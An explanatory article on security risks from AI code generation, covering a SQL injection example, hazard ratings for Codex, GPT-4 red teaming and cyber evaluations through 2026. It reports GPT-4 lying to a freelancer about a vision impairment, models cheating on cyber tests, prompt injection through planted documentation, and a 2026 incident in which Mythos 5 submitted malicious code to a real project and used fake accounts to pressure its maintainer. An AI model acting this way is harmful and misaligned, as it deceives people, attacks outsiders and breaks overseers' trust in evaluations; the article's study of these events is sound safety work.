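# How new AI capabilities create new risks: the case of insecure generated code

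## What it means for a new capability to create new risks

In March 2023 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program that produces text, including computer code, in reply to a request. OpenAI also published a system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The *GPT-4 System Card* states, "The additional capabilities of GPT-4 also lead to new risk surfaces." A capability is something a model can do. A risk surface is the set of ways a system can fail, people can misuse it, or attackers can get at it. The claim is that this set grows as models become able to do more.

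The lines just before that sentence are easy to overlook. There OpenAI lists risks already known from smaller models, such as hate speech and social bias, and insecure code is on that list: GPT-4 can write code "that is compromised or vulnerable". Only then do the new risk surfaces come in, as something further, and the sentence names none of them. So by OpenAI's own account insecure code was an old risk in 2023. (OpenAI does not define the two adjectives. In ordinary security usage, vulnerable code has a flaw that an attacker could use, while an attacker has already tampered with compromised code.)

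A few pages later, however, OpenAI lists coding, along with reasoning and knowledge retention, as an area where GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 and GPT-3, and adds that many of these improvements bring new safety challenges. The two passages can both be true if the type of flaw stays the same but the flaw spreads further. GPT-3 (2020) solved none of the 164 small programming problems in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), so hardly anyone was going to run its programs, whatever security holes they had. Once a model's programs work, people put them into products, where attackers can reach the same holes.

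### Three ways an ability adds risk

The paper by Chen and colleagues introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code. Its few paragraphs on security describe three ways in which a model's skill at programming adds risk.

A model can write flawed code. For example, a user might ask for a login page and get one that works but also admits unauthorized users. Nobody intended harm when the model wrote the page, but an attacker may exploit the flaw a year later. Chen and colleagues advised that qualified people review Codex's code before running or trusting it.

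People can also misuse the skill deliberately. When Chen and colleagues tried to get malicious code out of Codex, it did badly at complete malicious programs and struggled with the inputs that attackers use against databases, but it easily wrote code that encrypts every file in a folder and its subfolders. Such code could be part of a backup tool or the core of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. The researchers concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware, but expected that more powerful models would need further study. GPT-4's outside testers reached a similar view in 2023, finding that it could explain some security flaws but was poor at building attacks on them. Newer models have long since surpassed both, so these findings offer little reassurance about current models.

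Finally, the ability can let a third party attack an honest user by planting something in the material that goes into the model. Chen and colleagues recommended treating public code used as training data as untrusted, because attackers may be able to corrupt it so that a model later behaves in a way they chose. Attackers can also plant instructions in files that a model reads while it works. Suppose a project's documentation contains a line telling any AI tool to send the project's passwords to an outside address. A model that opens the file to learn how the project works may act on the line as if the user had written it. This attack is called prompt injection. The risk is hard to remove without losing the ability, since reading the documentation is only useful if the contents affect what the model does next.

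Distinguishing between flawed output, misuse and attack matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. That helps against misuse, but it does not prevent the model from writing insecure code in response to a harmless request, such as one for a login page. A single incident can also involve more than one of these problems. An attacker might corrupt training data so that the model writes vulnerable code for honest users, who would see only a program that works.

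### A login query written two ways

A small example makes "works but insecure" concrete. A website keeps its users' names and passwords in a database, and a function has to check whether a visitor's name and password match a row in the table. Programs put such questions to databases in a language called SQL. Here is the function in Python, written twice:

```python
def login_joined(db, name, password):
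    query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name
             + "' AND password = '" + password + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchone() is not None

def login_params(db, name, password):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name, password)).fetchone() is not None
```

`login_joined` inserts the visitor's input into the text of the query. `login_params` sends the database a query with two question marks as placeholders and passes the input separately as parameters to fill them.

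Now let the table hold one user, alice, whose password is tulip42, and run these checks on each version in turn:

```python
# functional test
assert login(db, "alice", "tulip42") == True
assert login(db, "alice", "daisy17") == False

# dynamic security test
assert login(db, "alice' --", "anything") == False
```

The first two checks make up a functional test, which tests whether a program does what somebody asked. The right password should let alice in and a wrong one should keep her out. Both versions pass, so a programmer who ran only these checks would have no reason to prefer either.

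The last check uses an input that no ordinary visitor would type. In `login_joined` it produces this query:

```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND password = 'anything'
```

The quotation mark after alice closes the name early. The two hyphens begin a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check. The database then looks up alice by name alone, and the attacker is logged in as her without knowing her password. In `login_params`, the database treats the same input entirely as a name. It searches for a user named `alice' --`, finds none, and the function returns false.

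The flaw in `login_joined` is a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner forbids. The check that exposed it is a dynamic security test, which runs a program on an attack input to see whether the attack succeeds.

Security specialists keep two public lists with similar names. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered list of types of flaw, in which SQL injection is CWE-89. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a list of vulnerabilities found in particular products, and each entry is called a CVE. Thousands of CVEs can have the same CWE type. If a company sold shop software containing `login_joined` and a researcher reported the vulnerability, it could get its own CVE, with CWE-89 listed as its type.

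`login_params` passes the security test but is still unsafe. Both versions compare passwords as plain text, so anyone who steals the table has every password in it. Real sites store a scrambled form instead. Neither the functional test nor the injection test detects this flaw, because a dynamic test only detects attacks that somebody thought to include in it.

GPT-4 could already recognise the injection flaw in 2023. In an example in the system card, OpenAI gave it a program and asked for a list of vulnerabilities. GPT-4 identified a function that built an SQL query by string concatenation, as `login_joined` does, and recommended parameterized queries instead. OpenAI warns that it hand-picked the card's examples, so this one shows that the model could find the flaw, but not how often it did. The model was also answering a question about security, which a user who just wants a login page hasn't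 asked.

### How a language model writes code

A language model writes a program the way it writes anything else, one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. For example, `query` is likely to come after `return db.execute(`. The software around the model picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a function.

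The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of existing text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. GPT models usually then go through a second stage, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. To make Codex, Chen and colleagues collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They removed files that looked machine-generated or otherwise odd, then trained a GPT model further on the remaining 159 gigabytes.

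That procedure does not run the program it produces. Chen and colleagues ran the programs afterwards. They gave the model 164 problems, each with the opening of a function and an English description of what it should do, and counted a program as correct if it passed that problem's functional tests (7.7 on average). Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. With a hundred attempts each, it solved 70.2%, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed.

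Simple probability helps explain that jump. If 2 out of 200 attempts at a problem are correct, a single attempt drawn at random succeeds 1% of the time, but a random hundred of those attempts will contain at least one correct program about 75% of the time. So a model that is usually wrong can be very useful to someone who has good tests and uses them to choose among its attempts. But the tests select only for what they measure. If `login_joined` and `login_params` were both among the hundred attempts, both would pass a functional test.

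Chen and colleagues thought it possible that developers would one day train models to write more secure code than the average programmer does, but they called this "far from certain".

### From autocompletion to agents

In 2021, GitHub built a version of Codex into GitHub Copilot, an autocompletion tool. A programmer typed the beginning of a function, Copilot proposed a continuation, and the programmer accepted it, changed it or kept typing. Chen and colleagues point out that a tool like this normally has no tests for picking the best of many attempts, and it can't practically show the user a hundred of them. The safeguard was the programmer, who saw the proposed lines and had to decide whether to use them.

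With chat assistants, a user could describe a whole program in English and paste the answer into a file. In February 2025 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for a looser form of this practice, in which people describe the software they want and accept the model's code with little review. Some of them cannot review it because they have never learned to program.

Coding agents spread in the first half of 2025. A coding agent is a model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. The model still writes one token at a time, but it runs in a loop. The user gives it a task, such as "add a login page", and the model writes a request to open a file. Ordinary software opens the file and appends its contents to the text, and the model continues from there. It may request another file, write an edit, or run the project's tests and get the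 error messages back. The loop ends when the model writes that the job is done. Testers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had already run GPT-4 in a simple loop like this before its release to see what it could do by itself.

Copilot has changed in a similar way. According to *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026), by October 2026 the Copilot app could run agents on several projects at once, and a new system called Copilot Fusion selected the model, or mix of models, for each step of a task.

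An agent that can run tests has an advantage over autocompletion because it can also run security tests, and could in principle catch the hole in `login_joined` before any human sees the code. But the loop also adds risks. An autocompletion tool that took in a poisoned file could at worst propose a bad line, which a programmer then had to accept. An agent reads far more material from far more people, and it can run a command before anyone has looked. Human review used to happen line by line, but now it often happens at the end, when the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that somebody has to approve before it becomes part of the project.

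More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to the company's annual figures (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). The true share is probably higher, because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. The figure is a share of proposed changes, not of lines of code, and it excludes code that people wrote with autocompletion or pasted from a chat.

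Nobody has a good number for the share of all new code that AI writes. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its own new code and that engineers approved the results. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares that figure with two surveys and finds that each measures something different, so averaging them would be meaningless.

Rojas reports that in the GitHub data, about 87% of the pull requests that agents started changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. The work of checking has shifted to reviewers, who may have more to read, in code they did not write.

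## How developers assess the risks of a new capability

Before a model is released, hardly anyone has used it, so its developer has no accidents to count. Engineers who build aircraft and weapons face the same problem and usually do a hazard analysis. They list the ways a system could cause harm, rate the severity and likelihood of each, and use the ratings to decide what to fix. OpenAI adapted this method for Codex. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explains the adapted method and goes through three sample hazards.

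### Measuring ability before rating risk

The first step was to find out what Codex could do. Traditional engineering hardly needs this step, because anyone assessing a new brake already knows roughly what brakes do and how they fail. Nobody knew that about Codex, so the researchers gave it programming requests of increasing difficulty, and a human expert had to interpret the results.

Codex could handle two or three variables that depended on each other, but struggled with four or more. It could usually follow a simple safety rule, such as never dividing by zero. It failed at concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once and have to coordinate. It worked best on problems that fit into one function or module, and could not handle a high-level specification for an aircraft. Whether the code was correct often depended on a single word in the request, so any statement about what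 Codex could do is somewhat unreliable.

Next, the researchers listed hazards from six sources: the uses people might make of Codex, alignment (how well its behaviour matches what the user intends), the design of the product around it, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. One design hazard was that programmers would trust the model too much and stop checking its work, which the researchers call "falling asleep at the wheel".

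Khlaaf and colleagues then gave each hazard a number for severity and a letter for probability. Category 1, catastrophic, includes death and the loss of a whole system. Category 2, critical, covers injuries that put several people in hospital and errors with serious consequences for many people. Category 3 covers errors that affect a few people, and category 4 covers harm that doesn't last. The letters, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), follow a US Department of Defense safety standard. Engineers in older fields can often base such letters on measured frequencies, but Khlaaf and colleagues mostly lacked the data, so they estimated the letters from the ability tests.

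The number and letter together give the decision:

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable | undesirable | acceptable with review |
| 2: critical | unacceptable | unacceptable | undesirable | undesirable | acceptable with review |
| 3: major | unacceptable | undesirable | undesirable | acceptable with review | acceptable with review |
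| 4: minor | acceptable with review | acceptable with review | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means the company should stop operations and fix the problem immediately. "Undesirable" means upper management has to decide whether to accept the risk. After choosing controls, the researchers rate the hazard again and look up the new decision.

### Two hazards, before and after controls

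One of the sample hazards is vulnerable code. In this scenario, a programmer uses Copilot to improve a project that already contains a bug, perhaps unnoticed. Codex continues in the same style and suggests more flawed code, which puts the security and privacy of the product's users at risk. In a project full of queries built like `login_joined`, for example, the model might well write the next query the same way. The researchers had reason to expect this because Chen and colleagues had found that, after a buggy prompt, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of writing.

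Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B, which is unacceptable. Their controls were static analysis (searching source code for known insecure patterns without running it), training aimed at blocking malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. With these in place, they rated it 2C. The likelihood rating improved from B to C, but the severity rating stayed at 2, which makes sense because a vulnerability that gets past the controls does as much damage as before. A 2C rating is still undesirable, so even with all these controls, a manager would have to decide to accept the risk.

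I would conclude little from that one step, because the letters are judgements and Khlaaf and colleagues call the size of each control's effect an open question. The rating also seems inconsistent with events. Read literally, 2B means that a company should stop operations, yet programmers were already using Copilot in 2021. However, the published rows are simplified samples, so they may not match the ratings behind any actual release decision.

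The other hazard is much worse but received a milder rating. A malicious user describes an aerospace or weapons system, and Codex writes enough of it to help them build something that kills people. The severity is 1, the highest level, but the overall rating was 1E, acceptable with management review, because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks and couldn't write something as broad and loosely specified as a weapons system.

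If a later model gets better at large designs and nothing else changes, the hazard moves from 1D, which is undesirable and requires a routine review, to 1C, which is unacceptable and requires stopping operations. This can happen even if nobody becomes more malicious and the developer makes no mistakes.

The controls for this hazard were limits on how much people could use Codex and on its writing of helper functions. Khlaaf and colleagues rated the hazard 3E with these controls, which leads to the same decision as 1E. If the controls worked equally well on the stronger model, they would turn 1C into 3C, which is merely undesirable. That seems doubtful, because a change from 1 to 3 implies a less deadly weapon, and it is hard to see why usage limits would have that effect, though they might slow somebody down. One would expect them to improve the letter, which rates likelihood, but the hazard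 already had the lowest likelihood rating for Codex.

A risk rating based on what a model cannot do is valid only while the model still cannot do it. The researchers' check on this hazard was therefore to keep testing Codex's capabilities for as long as the product existed.

### Outside experts and GPT-4

For GPT-4, OpenAI relied heavily on red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail to find its flaws. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. The experts started with the areas that seemed most dangerous and tested again as OpenAI added safeguards. Much of what the system card reports about risk concerns an early version with few safeguards, because that version showed what the model could do with little restriction.

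The card names twelve risk areas:

- false statements presented as fact
- harmful content
- bias and unequal quality of service
- disinformation
- weapons
- privacy
- cybersecurity
- risky emergent behaviours, such as acquiring resources
- interactions with other systems
- economic effects
- faster and less careful AI development across the industry
- overreliance by users

The entry on interactions with other systems contains the clearest case of an ability that GPT-4 lacked on its own. A red teamer connected the model to tools for searching the chemical literature, looking up molecules, proposing modified compounds and checking whether a supplier sold them. The red teamer started with a harmless leukaemia drug and asked for a similar compound that was new and available to buy. GPT-4 used the tools one after another and found purchasable alternatives. OpenAI warns that the same procedure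 could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

The red teamer also tried to buy one of the chemicals. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the red teamer's home, and OpenAI doesn't know why. So part of the risk depended on how carefully a chemical supplier checks addresses, which testing the model alone could not have measured.

In another test, the Alignment Research Center examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources without help, and found that it could not. During the test, the model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The center tested an earlier version of GPT-4 and could not train it further for the task. OpenAI acknowledges that the version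 it released was better in some of the respects that had held earlier versions back, so the negative result applies to a somewhat weaker model.

OpenAI is fairly open about other limits too. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and many had advanced degrees or industry experience. Its recruitment probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. The weapons testers assessed what the model could do, but not how likely anyone was to use it that way. Codex's hazard analysis had tried to estimate probability, if only roughly. Red teaming is good at showing that a failure is possible, and fifty experts can find failures that a developer would not think of. But if they don't find a particular failure, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist, and a manager can't tell from a list of failures which to fix first.

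### Skill at cyberattack, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Chen and colleagues saw little danger of Codex helping malware authors, because attackers already had tools that were at least as good. When they asked the model to find vulnerabilities, it did worse than even rudimentary static analysis tools and never gave a better or faster result. They also monitored online forums and found enthusiasm for automating programming, but no mention of using language models to write malware. However, they expected sufficiently capable models to become very good at finding flaws that depend on a program's purpose, such as a missing permission check, which simple pattern searches tend to miss.

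Two years later, OpenAI described GPT-4's cybersecurity abilities as "not vastly superior" to those of earlier models. The outside experts found it useful for writing deceptive emails if they supplied background on the target, but poor at finding suitable targets. It did not improve on existing tools for scouting a network or exploiting flaws. Still, OpenAI thought GPT-4 continued a trend of making some steps of an attack cheaper.

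Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave very different ratings in 2026. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most capable model it had evaluated so far on cyber tasks. Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 and modestly above Claude Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as developing exploits (working attacks on a vulnerability). A later card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that these models matched or outscored Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests.

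One of the tests is ExploitGym, which four research institutions built with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Anthropic, it measures how well models can exploit 898 real vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed. The vulnerabilities come from many projects, including V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GPT-4 did poorly at this kind of work in 2023.

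Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks, but the model still did better at them than Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skills mainly to general improvement. Opus 5 was better at identifying vulnerabilities but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. If Anthropic is right about the cause, a developer cannot avoid this risk just by leaving attacks out of the training, because a model that gets better at understanding programs also gets better at finding their vulnerabilities.

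These ratings don't form a single scale. Chen and colleagues compared Codex with existing tools, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with both tools and earlier models, and Anthropic's summaries mostly compare one Claude model with another. A rating such as "far ahead of Opus 4.8" means little to someone who doesn't know how good Opus 4.8 was. The scores may also mislead. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can get a high score without having the skill that the test should measure. Even so, the direction of change is clear, because the first model was rated worse than rudimentary scanners and recent ratings concern attacks on real browsers.

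Developers have responded by controlling access to the skill. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic releases Fable 5 generally with safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic's evidence suggested that breaking these safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. In the terms of the Codex analysis, the safeguards lower the probability of misuse, but its severity stays high. Testers routinely switch such safeguards off to find out the most that a model can do.

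### The July 2026 incident

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in its automated tests, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Then, in late July 2026, AISI ran the model on a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards.

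During one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the evaluation within an hour. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places them in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took no such action in their combined 44 runs.

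The testers had removed the safeguards and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, so the one-in-five figure does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use. In some runs, a configuration error also made the task look impossible within its intended limits, which may have led the model to try other routes. But AISI points out that the model did the same in some runs with correct instructions.

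Mythos 5 may have attacked the maintainer because it took them for part of the simulation. It had called the people it targeted "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue with a simulator in place of the internet. They separately asked it whether attacking would cause harm.

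After about four additions of evidence, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every observed run. Attacks dropped sharply when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, but it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Mistaken identity therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model could answer correctly about harm when asked, but during the task it often didn't raise the subject. When it did, it often argued on poor grounds that the target was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random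 confusion would presumably have produced some errors in the other direction.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, most markedly Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they answered, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be undergoing an alignment test, which makes the result less reassuring. The size of the gap between answers and behaviour also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch.

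In this incident, the model itself produced the compromised code and tried to get it into other people's software. No person wanted to harm the project, and nobody had tampered with the model's instructions, so the incident doesn't fit neatly into the categories of flawed output, misuse and attack by an outsider. Tests have reached real systems in other cases too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber evaluations. The testers had told these models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

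In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cyber evaluations. Earlier tests had not predicted the behaviour, and Anthropic changed the rating only after it occurred by accident.

### What the cards report about ordinary code

All these tests measure what a model can do to other people's software, and they reveal much less about the software it writes for its users. OpenAI gives no figure in the cybersecurity section of the GPT-4 card for how often the model writes vulnerable code. Chen and colleagues had at least measured one kind of insecure output from Codex, weak encryption settings.

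Anthropic lists five cyber capability evaluations with a similar focus for Opus 5: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. It also adds AISI's tests on cyber ranges. Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, reviewed the benchmarks in Anthropic's launch graph for Fable 5, three of which are on this list, and concluded that they mostly measure attack skills. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also reports resistance to misuse. In Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A model could do well on all these tests and still write insecure code such as `login_joined` when a user asks for a login page.

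There is a case for testing attack skill first when time is limited, because that is where growing ability has most obviously increased a potentially catastrophic risk. But vulnerable code was the hazard that Khlaaf and colleagues rated unacceptable when models could barely manage a single module, and agents now write far more of the code that people use.

Endor Labs used a different test, which asks an agent to fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking the program. Fable 5, using Anthropic's coding tool, scored 59.8% on the functional measure and 19.0% on the security measure. Repairing old flaws is a different task from writing new code, and Endor Labs has a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a model with outstanding attack skills will use them to protect the code it is working on.

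## Why models write insecure code

A model that can build working attacks on a browser has almost certainly learned what SQL injection is, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation when it writes a login page vulnerable to it. Researchers have proposed several other causes, some with much better evidence than others, and more than one can affect the same program.

### Imitation of public code

The oldest explanation is that models learn insecure coding patterns from their training data. Chen and colleagues expected this of Codex because public code contains many known security flaws.

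Researchers used five prompts for different code libraries to ask Codex models to create RSA keys or set up AES, two standard encryption methods. They collected about 30,000 samples and counted a sample as clearly insecure if the RSA key was shorter than 2,048 bits, or if AES ran in ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so reveals patterns. The models often chose these insecure settings, and larger models were not reliably better, even across a tenfold range of sizes.

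In another experiment, Codex tended to write worse code after a buggy prompt. Chen and colleagues took 30 of their programming problems and wrote a solution to each with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. Then they gave Codex new problems, each preceded by three solved examples that were either all correct or all buggy. The gap between its results after correct and buggy examples grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The gap probably grew because public code with one bug tends to have others, and larger models are better at predicting what usually comes next.

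Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, as distinct from incompetence. They considered a model misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell when users want A and when they want B. Codex could write better code, as it did after correct examples. As for telling what users want, the researchers assumed, without testing it, that a little further training would teach the model to detect the instruction to write correct code.

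One could object that the buggy examples confused Codex, as any strange input might, and left it unable to write good code. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be a large factor. GitHub is full of poor code, and they had chosen common kinds of bug, so the examples should not have been strange to the model. Their argument is reasonable but doesn't settle the matter, because a model can be familiar with buggy code and still be unable to write anything better straight after reading it.

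The bugs in this experiment made programs give wrong answers but were not security holes. Chen and colleagues predicted that insecure code would likewise lead to more insecure code, but a later experiment described in *SoK* (2025) does not support this prediction. It used 200 functions with known vulnerabilities. Given the same instructions, models that saw the patched versions reproduced the flaws at least as often as models that saw the vulnerable ones. However, a security patch may change only a line or two, so the two groups may have read nearly the same code.

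More evidence exists about training data, but most of it is indirect. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) presents a way to find potentially vulnerable code in the Stack v2, the largest public curated dataset for training models on code. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of the research, cites an audit of another training collection. The audit found 19,944 files with known vulnerabilities that were fixed in later versions, so a model trained on the collection learns from the unfixed files. The review also counts ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure output.

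*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) traces one security flaw, path traversal, from public code to chatbots. The flaw lets a visitor read files outside the folder that a web server is meant to share, and the same faulty code appears in many GitHub projects. When the researchers asked popular chatbots of the time for such a server without mentioning security, 76 of the 80 programs they got were vulnerable.

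A more direct test is to train one model on flawed code and another on cleaned code. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) did this with a collection of Python functions, using a static analysis tool to remove those with detectable vulnerabilities. The paper concluded that secure training data matters but that models and evaluations also need to improve. This filtering leaves in any flaw the tool misses.

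A model picks up flawed patterns by imitating public code, which also contains many safe database queries. Imitation therefore does not explain why the model writes `login_joined` when it has also seen code like `login_params`.

### Requests that leave security out

People who ask for a login page usually don't mention attackers. In *Poster*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on vague requests like this. Expert reviewers, helped by static analysis and GPT-5, judged 66% of the resulting programs vulnerable.

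In another set of requests, the user asked for something that conflicts with good security practice, such as turning off certificate checks. The rate there was 52%, a better result than one might expect. Ma and colleagues suggest that an open conflict makes models more cautious. If so, even a bad instruction about security may be better than none, because it at least mentions security.

The sample request that Ma and colleagues print already asks for secure code in general terms, and the improved version adds particular dangers to avoid, such as command injection. The study therefore mostly compares vague requests for security with specific ones. The specific guidance reduced vulnerability rates by 37% to 45%, depending on the model.

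*SecureForge* (2026) reports that harmless requests produced vulnerable code more often than adversarial ones did. It suggests that this is because safety training has made models resist malicious users but has done little to prevent accidental harm.

Models often write insecure code even when asked for secure code, so a lack of security instructions is not the whole cause. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested five models on 50 programming requests, with instructions to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage and wraps around to a small one. The instructions reduced the average share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 got worse by 2, which is one program out of 50. Memory allocation flaws remained about as common as before.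 Blain and Noiseux suspect that this is because models imitate public C code, which rarely includes the necessary check. They founded a company that sells code verification and used their own tool to count the vulnerable programs, so they have an interest in high numbers.

The chatbots in *Eradicating the Unseen*, which were older models, responded better. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 95% to 70% when the researchers asked for secure code at the start, and to 52.5% when they first got a program and then asked the chatbot to secure it. It clearly helps to mention security, but how much seems to depend on how specific the request is and on the type of flaw.

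### Rewards for working code

Many coding models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and become more likely to repeat the approaches that score well. If the score depends only on functional tests, a secure solution scores no higher than an insecure one that passes the same tests.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the login function. Five resemble the insecure `login_joined`, one resembles the secure `login_params`, and two don't work. Working attempts score 1 and failures score 0. A common training method compares each score with the group's average, here 0.75, so each working attempt gets +0.25 and each failure gets −0.75. (The method also divides by the spread of the scores, which rescales all these numbers equally.) Training then makes both working versions more likely, but it reinforces the insecure version five times and the secure version only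 once. Rewards that ignore security could therefore strengthen a habit that the model first acquired by imitation.

The arithmetic is sound, but there is little direct evidence that this happens in practice. A clean test would be to train copies of one model with rewards that differ only in whether security tests count, but such comparisons are hard to find. Developers of commercial models also publish little about what they reward.

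Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *SecureVibe*. They note that most training methods for coding agents aim to complete functional tasks. They also trained Qwen 3.5 35B, a model that anyone can download, on solutions that had passed both functional and security tests. On tasks from real projects, the share of solutions that worked rose from 58% to 62%, but the share that both worked and were secure fell from 13% to 9%. On tasks that required building a web application from scratch, both shares rose. The model learned from examples and not from rewards, so the result shows only that training can improve function without improving security, even when every example has passed security tests.

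### Security work that agents skip

Wang and colleagues also examined what agents do before they submit insecure code. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.5 35B with the same tools on SusVibes, a set of 186 Python tasks that each require implementing a security-sensitive feature in a real project. They compared the two models only on tasks where both had written working code, which reduces the influence of general programming skill.

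GPT-5.6 Sol then read the records of the work and labelled three activities. Planning meant identifying a security risk and deciding what to do about it, coding meant adding a protection, and testing meant writing or running a check of a security property. The main analysis counted an activity only if it addressed the flaw that the benchmark tests for. Qwen, the less secure agent, was less than half as likely as the other agent to plan and test effectively.

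For each task, the researchers subtracted Qwen's result from GPT-5.6 Sol's. If only GPT-5.6 Sol planned, for example, the difference in planning was 1, and if both planned or neither did, it was 0. They calculated the difference in passing the security tests in the same way, and then measured how closely the differences went together. They also compared secure and insecure solutions within a set of 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol alone:

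| Security work | Correlation with security, between the two models | Correlation with security, within GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.497 | 0.285 |
| Coding | 0.652 | 0.469 |
| Testing | 0.186 | 0.199 |

A correlation of 0 means two quantities have no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. Between the models, that share is about 43% for coding, 25% for planning and 3% for testing.

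These numbers cannot show that planning makes code secure. On an easy task, an agent may find a danger obvious and both mention it and avoid it, without the mention contributing anything. The figure for coding is also high partly because adding the right protection is nearly the same as passing a test for it. One of the two models being compared also did the labelling. The step that matched activities to flaws hid which model had done the work, but the automatic checks on the labels confirmed only that the quoted evidence existed, not that the judgements were right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that task difficulty and other factors may explain part of the pattern.

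A training experiment provides somewhat better evidence of cause. Qwen wrote more secure code after training on a mix that included planning and testing examples than after training on a similar-sized mix without them.

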